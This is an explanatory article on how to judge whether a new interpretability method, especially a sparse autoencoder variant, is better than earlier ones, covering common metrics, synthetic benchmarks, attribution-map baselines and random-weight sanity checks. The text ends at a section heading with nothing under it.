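# How to judge whether a new interpretability method is better than the old ones

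## What interpretability methods produce and how they are scored

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks represent internally and how they turn inputs into outputs. Most current work concerns large language models. New methods appear frequently, and almost every one is presented with a table or graph showing that it beats earlier ones. To judge these results, a reader needs to know what kind of object the method produces and what the reported numbers measure.

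A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is a running total of what the layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the numbers at any point in the model activations. In GPT-2 small, an old and much studied model from OpenAI, the list has 768 entries. It helps to think of the list as a point in 768-dimensional space, because many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

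For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B both represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

### Probes, steering directions, circuits and dictionaries

Suppose a researcher wants to find "days of the week" inside a model. The most direct tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns an activation vector x into a probability:

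p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The researcher collects sentences with and without day names, records the activations, and fits the weights w and the offset b so that p comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. The weights w are then a direction for the concept. A cheaper way to get a direction is difference-in-means, which needs labels but no fitting. It subtracts the average activation without the concept, μ₀, from the average activation with it, μ₁:

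v = μ₁ − μ₀

Either direction can also serve for steering, which means changing the model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest recipe adds the vector, multiplied by a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used a version of this on Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged the activations for each day over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." To move a Monday sentence to Tuesday, it added the Tuesday average and subtracted the Monday average. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with a Monday average of (2, 1) and a Tuesday average of (2, 3), v would be (0, 2). With α = 1, a Monday sentence at (2.5, 1.2) would move to (2.5, 3.2).

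A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. GPT-2 has the circle of days, yet it answered only 8 of 49 questions from Engels and colleagues, such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31. To explain how Mistral does it, a researcher would look for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts, such as layers, neurons or learned directions, that together account for one behaviour. Here the circuit would hold "Monday", carry it to the end of the question and combine it with "two days". The standard test is activation patching, in which the researcher swaps activations from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. Engels and colleagues used a variant. They changed the position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so that nothing outside the circle could interfere.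 In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a run with the other day.

Probes and circuits both start from a concept or behaviour that somebody picked in advance, whereas a dictionary is a large collection of directions that a training procedure finds without labels. One of these directions may turn out to be active on day names. Each direction then needs a further product, a written explanation of what it stands for. Another language model usually writes this explanation, such as "names of days of the week", from passages on which the direction is active.

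Interpretability methods produce different kinds of output, which makes them hard to compare. One method describes an activation in terms of vocabulary tokens, another in terms of a probe's label, and a third in terms of learned directions that still need names. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why comparisons across methods are rare. To compare four methods, Bhalla and colleagues had to rewrite them in a common encode-and-decode form and supply the missing decoders.

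### The sparse autoencoder

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the dictionary method with the most published comparisons. It is usually motivated by the superposition hypothesis. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a model with n numbers per token may encode far more than n concepts as partly overlapping directions, because only a few concepts are active on any given input. They add that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be worth having even if the hypothesis were false.

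An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each entry of f belongs to one latent. The matching column of W_dec is the direction the latent writes, and the entry says how strongly the latent is active. The number of latents is the SAE's width. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Training minimises a loss with two parts, the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty S with weight λ:

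Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

Lowering one part of the loss tends to raise the other. In the oldest version, S is the sum of the entries of f, known as the L1 norm, and penalizing it makes those entries too small. For example, if an SAE has a single latent whose correct value is 1, and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. The minimum is at f = 1/2, so the trained SAE gives the latent half its correct value. This is called shrinkage, and much of the later work on SAEs began as an attempt to remove it. The main variants differ as follows.

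- The ReLU SAE, the original form, sets negative values to zero and uses the L1 penalty.
- The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues separates the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of how strongly, and penalises only the decision.
- The TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced it for language models.
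- The JumpReLU SAE gives every latent its own threshold, leaves values above the threshold unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*).
- The BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold takes over, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains.
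- The Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together: the first few latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full width.

The Matryoshka design addresses a different problem from shrinkage. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out that the pressure for sparsity can distort what a wide dictionary contains. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a general one, as when one latent for days of the week becomes seven latents for single days. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a latent in a 300-latent SAE that was active on female words and names. Its counterpart in a 1,000-latent SAE no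 longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent represented that name instead.

### The common scores

Sparsity is the easiest to measure, using L0, the average number of latents per token with a value above zero. An L0 of 40 means the SAE uses an average of 40 latents to describe a token, whatever the SAE's width.

Reconstruction has two common scores. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error from always guessing the average activation x̄:

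Explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

If the SAE's mean squared error is 20 and the error of the constant guess is 100, explained variance is 0.8. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which here is 0.2.

The other score, loss recovered, measures the damage to the model's predictions. The researcher replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the model carry on, and records its cross-entropy loss (CE), the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The score places that loss on a scale whose bottom end is the loss with the activations set to zero:

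Loss recovered = 1 − (CE with SAE − CE of model) / (CE with zeros − CE of model)

The bottom of the scale is a language model with its residual stream zeroed, which is practically useless, so an SAE can score close to 100% and still make the model noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on this measure when they inserted it into GPT-4. Yet the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

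The automated interpretability score tests whether a latent has a meaning that can be stated in a sentence. One language model reads passages on which the latent is active and writes a description. A judge model, which may be the same one, then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. Papers score these predictions differently. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a model predict the latent's activation strength on every token and reported the correlation with the true strengths. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, has the judge say which of fourteen passages activate the latent and reports the accuracy. Ten of the fourteen passages are random. If none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time, so an accuracy of 0.8 is weaker evidence of a good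 description than a correlation of 0.8.

The score can also favour descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well on an earlier version of the test, even though it also covers every other use of the word.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept. In the SAEBench version, the researcher averages each latent's activity over a text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between examples with the concept and examples without it. The researcher then trains a logistic-regression probe on only those k averages, and the score is the probe's accuracy on new examples. The score depends a good deal on k. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a single SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B had an average accuracy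 of 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five.

Suppose, for example, that half the sentences in a test set name a day of the week, with each day equally common. An SAE with one clean latent for all seven days scores close to 1 at k = 1. If the SAE instead has seven clean latents, one for each day, the best single latent catches one seventh of the positive examples and gets all the negative ones right, for an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/14, or about 0.57. The same SAE scores close to 1 at k = 7.

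Steering methods need their own scores, because steering strongly enough will put any topic into the output but ruin the text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore measure separately how often the intended concept appears and how coherent the text remains. Another benchmark, AxBench, focuses on steering methods.

### No list of true features

In an ordinary prediction task, methods can be scored against known answers. For example, two programs that sort photographs of cats and dogs can be run on the same thousand labelled photographs, and the one with fewer mistakes is better at that task. But nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE found. Karvonen and colleagues and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both start from this problem. Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and stand in for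 the quality people care about.

A method can score perfectly on a proxy and have none of that quality. Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide SAE with exactly one latent active at a time. It could give every possible activation its own latent, so it would reconstruct all of them perfectly with the best possible L0 but reveal no structure.

Sparse probing does have labels, but they describe the text. They establish that a sentence contains a day name, but not whether the model has one internal unit for "day of the week", seven, or something else. The 0.57 above counts as a failure only if the model has one such unit.

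Even in this example, researchers disagree about whether the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that it does. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts but doubt this interpretation. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant words such as "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. The steering result seems to me the hardest to explain away, though it rules out only the idea that positions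 between days represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues also rely on a finding that the model's later layers are least sensitive to small changes near the seven days, but they concede that nobody yet knows how reliably such regions of low sensitivity mark the states a model actually uses.

Researchers know the correct features only when the data are artificial. Chanin used a synthetic stand-in for a language model with 16,384 fixed feature directions, where each activation is a sum of a few of them. An SAE trains on the activations without access to the directions. The researcher can then pair each learned direction with a true one, measure how closely they align, and check whether a proxy such as sparse probing ranks SAEs in the same order as this alignment does. Agreement is encouraging, but a real model may be built differently, and Chanin says that a metric that passes this test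 could still be wrong on a real model. The automated interpretability score can't be tested this way because the synthetic data contain no words to describe.

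## What "better" claims, and whether the metric can show it

A reviewer's first task is to restate the claim in words that a measurement could contradict. Suppose a paper says that its new SAE "finds better features" because it has an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for an older SAE with the same L0. Restated, the claim is that the new SAE reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. That may be true and useful, but the two numbers don't measure whether the latents have clear meanings, can steer the model, or play a part in its computation.

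Most claims that an interpretability method is better amount to one or more of these five:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Better reconstruction at equal sparsity | Explained variance and the model's loss on new text, at the same site, width and L0 |
| Better detection of known concepts | Accuracy on new labelled examples, next to that of a classifier trained directly on the activations |
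| Better control of behaviour | The model's outputs after an intervention, scored for the intended change, text quality and side effects, next to the results of prompts and simple steering vectors |
| Discovery of unknown concepts | Concepts that nobody supplied, confirmed on new data without the method's help |
| Closer match to the model's real computation | Correct predictions of what happens when someone changes the model's internals, and correct answers on systems with known workings |

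Control is easier to judge against a strong reference point. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* provides one for a single task, in which GPT-2 small should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers used labels to build a dictionary of the concepts that matter in this task. They then compared SAE latents with the dictionary and found Gated and TopK SAEs competitive on control. The SAE doesn't need to have learned the same features as the dictionary, only equally useful ones. However, the method needs a task that researchers already understand well, and there are few of those.

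A match to the model's computation is the hardest of the five to establish. An SAE can describe activations accurately in terms that the model never uses, just as GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle but still gets most weekday questions wrong. One useful check is whether retraining the SAE produces the same latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found that good scores on standard evaluations did not guarantee the same latents. For one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. A paper that presents particular latents as the model's own features should show that they recur, although two SAEs with different latents could both be right if each had learned a different part of a larger set.

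### Judging a method by what it discovers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers in the dispute over SAEs confuse discovery with detection and control. Large evaluations had found simple methods better than SAEs at detecting and steering concepts, yet other researchers kept reporting successes with SAEs. The failures were on tasks where a person names the concept beforehand, such as "Does this text mention dogs?", while the successes were on tasks where the concept is the answer, such as "What predicts engagement with a headline?" Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs can be poor at acting on known concepts and still be powerful for finding unknown ones.

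They also explain the failures. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the activation it came from, so a classifier that reads the activation directly has an advantage. Steering methods are often compared with a plain request in the prompt, and developers have trained chat models to follow requests. Neither advantage helps much if a person doesn't yet know which concept to ask about.

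Peng and colleagues' main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of texts with a measured outcome, such as headlines and their engagement figures. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. They picked the latents that best predicted the outcome and had a language model describe each one, turning each description into a hypothesis of the form "headlines that mention X get more engagement". This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases, direct prompting or the raw embeddings, and raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues' other example is Lindsey and colleagues' work on how a model writes rhymes. A learned direction for "rabbit" was active at the end of a poem's first line, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the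 model had planned the rhyme.

The headline study supports a claim of superiority better than the rabbit does, because it tested rival methods on the same task and data. The rabbit is a striking find, but Peng and colleagues report no attempt to find it with a rival method. Their division also sorts results that already existed. They accept that SAEs may still do well on known concepts, and that a researcher who cares mainly about steering has no reason to change course. A method that loses at detection still has to win a discovery test to show that it is good at discovery.

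Such a test is feasible because a discovered concept can be put into words. Anyone can then label the data for that concept without using the SAE, so an unreliable latent does little lasting harm. A fair version using the headlines would run as follows.

1. Split the headlines in two, and let every method see only the first half.
2. Have each method propose the same number of concepts, with the same language model writing the descriptions. The rivals should include a language model that simply reads the headlines and suggests ideas.
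3. Give the descriptions to labellers who don't know which method produced them, and have them mark every headline in the second half.
4. Count the distinct concepts that predict engagement in the second half, after correcting for the number of tests.

Testing the same number of concepts from each method matters because useless concepts sometimes pass by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 useless concepts yield one false success on average, and 200 yield ten. Dividing the threshold by the number of concepts (0.05/20 = 0.0025) keeps the chance of any false success to at most 5%. Counting only distinct concepts matters too, because "asks a question" and "contains a question mark" are essentially the same finding.

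When a method is meant to find something unknown inside a model, a researcher can test it by putting that thing there deliberately. For example, they can train a model to have a hidden habit and see which method helps people find it. The test may be less realistic, because a model forced to learn a chosen algorithm may be unlike ordinary models. But if the model is trained in the ordinary way, it may not learn the algorithm the researcher expected.

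### Testing a metric where the answer is known

Even a precise claim is worth little if the score doesn't follow the quality in question. Chanin audited six of SAEBench's scores against five requirements:

- The score should rank SAEs in order of their true quality, wherever someone can compute it.
- It should rise as an SAE trains.
- Scoring the same SAE twice should give the same result.
- Differences between SAEs should be larger than the score's own jitter from one training checkpoint to the next.
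- The ranking should not depend on an arbitrary setting, such as how many latents the test uses.

The requirements about repeat runs and jitter concern noise. The others concern whether the score measures the right thing, which even a perfectly repeatable score may not do.

Chanin's synthetic model comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Its 16,384 features are known, so true quality can be computed. The model packs these features into 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features (10,880) form 128 trees. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, as "dog" implies "animal", and siblings exclude each other, as "dog" excludes "bird". A few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language.

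The main measure of true quality is the mean correlation coefficient, which I will call recovery. It compares the SAE's directions with the real ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A program pairs each latent with a different true feature to maximize the total similarity, then averages over the pairs. Suppose latent A has a similarity of 0.9 with feature 1 and 0.2 with feature 2, while latent B has 0.8 and 0.3. The best pairing is A with 1 and B with 2, so recovery is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Matching both latents to feature 1 would give 0.85 and hide that neither latent matches feature 2 well.

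Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Its features really are directions, which is the situation SAEs were designed for, so an architecture that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence that the architecture will work on one.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

On this synthetic model, the architecture with the best reconstruction was not the one with the best recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance and poor recovery. Squeezing the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, raised the explained variance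 of Matching Pursuit SAEs further and lowered their recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the step-by-step procedure exploiting accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a starker gap on simpler data. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values.

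In one version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features.

In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features supplied about 55% of all feature appearances. All four architectures had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The uneven frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features.

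The most common 43% of features account for about 99% of appearances, so if TopK learned those, the features it missed hardly ever occur. In that case the failure matters less for some purposes, but it still matters to someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour. Either way, TopK recovered about five times as many features as its rivals but had the same explained variance, so the reconstruction score did not reflect the difference.

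*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes TopK's lead to its strict limit on how many latents can be active on each token, which leaves training less room to find another way to reconstruct the data. This explanation is plausible but untested. The lead also isn't good evidence that TopK is the best architecture, because it disappeared on real activations in the same paper, where SAEs with some parts frozen at random values remained competitive with the fully trained SAE.

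TopK's success can also depend on choosing the right k, which nobody knows for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the samples combined three features and half combined 20. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20, but only 24.2% with k = 30 and 23.4% with k = 50.

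The top-ranked architecture can change with the set-up, even on shared synthetic data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reran its four architectures on SynthSAEBench, and TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of the five they tested, which did not include TopK. The two studies used different recovery scores and partly different sparsity levels. Both found that reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery, and that conclusion looks much safer than either ranking.

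### Two scores that fall as training proceeds

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are SAEBench scores meant to show that an SAE isolates concepts well enough to remove one and leave the rest alone. SCR works like this:

1. Choose a target, such as being a doctor, and a spurious attribute, such as being male.
2. Train a probe to detect doctors on biased data that contains only male doctors and women in other jobs. The probe can succeed by reading either profession or gender.
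3. Find the N latents whose average activity differs most between texts about men and texts about women.
4. Set those latents to zero and test the probe on balanced data, where gender gives no clue to profession.
5. Compute how much of the damage done by the bias has gone:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy of biased probe) / (accuracy of unbiased probe − accuracy of biased probe)

For example, suppose the biased probe scores 0.70 on the balanced data and a probe trained on unbiased data scores 0.95. If removal raises the biased probe's score to 0.80, SCR is (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.4.

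TPP uses several classes of the same kind, such as four professions:

1. Train one probe for each profession.
2. Pick one profession, say nurse, and find the N latents whose removal most damages the nurse probe.
3. Set those latents to zero and measure the loss of accuracy in all four probes.
4. Subtract the average loss of the other three probes from the loss of the nurse probe, then repeat for each profession and average.

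If the nurse probe loses 0.20 and the others lose 0.04 on average, the result for nurse is 0.16. A high score means the SAE keeps the professions in separate latents.

Both procedures failed Chanin's tests. Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE each with k = 50 and k = 100, and scored them at intervals over 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved with training. TPP improved for all four SAEs when N was 10 or less and got worse for all four when N was 50 or more. SCR at the standard setting, N = 10, fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. The steeper decline was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens after warm-up. Four published SAEs that Chanin scored at the same setting ranged from 0.12 to 0.29, so a fall of that size could easily reverse a comparison.

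A falling score doesn't by itself show that the metric is flawed, because training minimises reconstruction error and might really make the latents less distinct. The synthetic model removes that doubt. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, using five architectures at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of the tests. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tests on rarer features served as a control, since a good score should not depend on features that the SAE has no latents for.

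The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and recovery across the 35 SAEs. A value of 1 means the SAEs rank in the same order on both, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
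| Sparse probing, single rare features (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its standard N = 10, TPP has no relation to recovery, and at every setting it tracks recovery more closely on the control features than on the features it is supposed to test. SCR seems to track recovery reasonably well at N = 10, but at N = 500 better SAEs tend to get worse scores.

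Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, called an oracle. Its directions (4,096 of them) and latent values exactly match the true ones, so its recovery is 1 by construction. With ten latents removed (N = 10), the oracle's SCR was lower than that of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though the best recovery among the trained SAEs was only about 0.79. One possible reason is that a perfect SAE keeps a simple concept in a single latent, so removing ten latents also deletes nine unrelated ones.

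SCR has a correlation of 0.65 at N = 10, but that figure depends heavily on experimental details. In a single-seed test that also included the oracle and some deliberately damaged SAEs, the correlation was 0.79 when the biased probe trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64. Across variants of the synthetic model, it ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Those last figures are rough, since each variant had only five trained SAEs, but a metric this sensitive to its settings can't show which of two similar methods is better. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP. A paper that relies on them to claim cleaner, more separable latents may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

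### Sparse probing and its ceiling

Sparse probing held up best. It correlated positively with recovery at every k and was mostly unaffected by the rare control features. The most reliable version that Chanin audited on real models was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes the probe more carefully.

The weakness of sparse probing is that SAEs of different quality can all score near the maximum. On single features with k = 16, almost all of the 35 SAEs had an accuracy above 0.99, while their recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracies of 0.993 and 0.995 therefore wouldn't show whether two SAEs were equally good or far apart. Combinations of features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active", gave a better ranking at that setting, presumably because they are harder to probe. When accuracies are near 1, a test with harder concepts or a smaller k is needed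 before concluding that SAEs are equally good.

The good results on the control features were partly due to this particular synthetic model. In two of the three variants, the correlation for rare features rose to about 0.7, because a probe could detect them indirectly from related latents. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

An SAE can also score high on this test and still be a worse detector than logistic regression. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the true feature it matched best, and measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same synthetic activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A paper that claims better detection needs to compare its SAE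 with logistic regression, even if the SAE beats every other SAE.

Sparse probing also ignores the SAE's decoder. It uses only the latents' activations, which depend on the encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and sparse-probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Neither score can support a claim about control, because steering with an SAE uses the decoder's directions.

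### Readable latents and useful latents

Many papers treat a high interpretability score as a sign that an SAE will be good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 90 SAEs (five architectures at six sparsity levels on three language models). They scored interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AxBench. For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents on ten instructions, using five to choose the steering strength and the other five to score the result.

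A judge model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

Steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so mentioning the concept often can't make up for gibberish.

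Wang and colleagues then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores order the same way minus the share they order differently, adjusted for ties. They found a τ of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

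The correlation between interpretability and steering also depended on sparsity. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, τ was 0.54. At an L0 of 520 it was −0.22, but each level had only 15 SAEs, and the interval for the second estimate (−0.59 to 0.16) includes zero. Most of the evidence for a link comes from the sparser SAEs, so an interpretability gain at a high L0 is especially weak evidence of better steering.

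Many latents steer badly whatever their description, so Wang and colleagues also tried choosing them by effect. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens, and kept those with large changes. Steering scores were on average 52.5% higher than with the best earlier selection rule. If the selection rule makes this much difference, a comparison of two SAEs has to use the same rule for both. Among the chosen latents, τ between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Part of that fall may come from the selection itself, since a correlation tends to weaken when only the strongest cases remain.

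### When the reference input picks the winner

Metrics can also go wrong because of a choice that looks like a technical detail. One clear example is the scoring of attribution maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to an image model's decision. The deletion score tests a map by replacing pixels, the most important first, and tracking how fast the model's output for the predicted class falls. The insertion score starts from an empty image and restores the most important pixels first. Both require choosing what stands in for a missing pixel, such as black, random noise or the average colour. This stand-in is the reference input. Researchers in this area call it a baseline, but they don't mean a rival method.

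*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods with the deletion score on over 2,000 images. The ranking, including the top method, changed with the baseline, which is the value used to replace deleted pixels. An author could therefore make a favoured method look best by choosing a baseline that suits it.

They proved that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. Take two pixels with values 1 and 5 and weights 3 and 1. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by weight times value, which is 3 for the first pixel and 5 for the second, so the second matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, which is 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first matters more. When pixels are replaced with zero, the best methods are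 those that rank pixels by weight times value, such as Gradient-Input and Integrated Gradients. When noise is added, the best are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which use only the weights. Neither group is wrong about the model, because replacing a pixel with zero and adding noise to it measure different effects.

The insertion score gave much steadier rankings across 11 references, but this stability may have little to do with what drives the model's decisions on ordinary images. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score builds up while the image is still mostly filler and unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score is mainly higher for maps that get the model out of this state quickly. They also found that, among the usual references, those that remove information well tend to produce unnatural images. They propose building a reference for each model, using an image that leaves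 the activations of the model's second-to-last layer close to zero.

Researchers face the same choice when they "remove" a latent, a neuron or a whole layer from a language model, because they must replace it with zero, an average, or an activation from another input. A paper that claims to have found the parts responsible for a behaviour should state which replacement it used and show that its method still performs best with a different one.

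## Controls with random parts

Nobody has an answer key for a real language model, but a researcher can still find out what a score is worth by computing it for something that can't have the quality in question. Suppose a paper claims that an SAE has found concepts a model learned in training, and supports this with a detection accuracy of 0.80, where guessing gives 0.50. The researcher repeats the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing, and gets 0.77. The share of the result that needs no learning is

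(control − guessing) / (method − guessing) = 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9

The score of 0.80 is then almost no evidence for the claim, because it would have been nearly as high if the claim were false. The claim may still be true, but testing it requires a different measurement.

What a control rules out depends on which part is random.

| Random part | What the researcher does | Explanation the control tests |
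|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Applies the complete method to an untrained network | The score comes from the input data or the network's architecture |
| Part of the method | Fixes some of the method's own parameters at random values and trains the rest | The score comes from the method's size or from its remaining parts |
| Labels | Trains the same probe to predict arbitrary labels | The probe learned the task by itself |

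### Saliency maps that ignore the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential use of random weights in image models. Saliency maps, another name for the attribution maps that Picard and colleagues scored, often look convincing because they trace the outline of an object. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector does that too, without using a model or training data. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output end and working down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

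The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel alters the output, changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, did too. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random, and so did Guided GradCAM. These two methods can't help anyone debug a model, because a broken model would produce almost the same map.

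Other methods passed or failed depending on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero when they kept the signs. A related method, Gradient-Input, shows why the shape can remain visible. In a linear model, it scores each pixel as its weight times its value, so a black pixel with value 0 always scores 0. The outline of a white digit on a black background therefore survives any randomisation of the weights.

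*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both versions of the test to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the random-weights version on its own new image classifier. The classifier's maps changed a lot, which the paper takes as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test can't show this, because a map may depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

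### Random labels for probes

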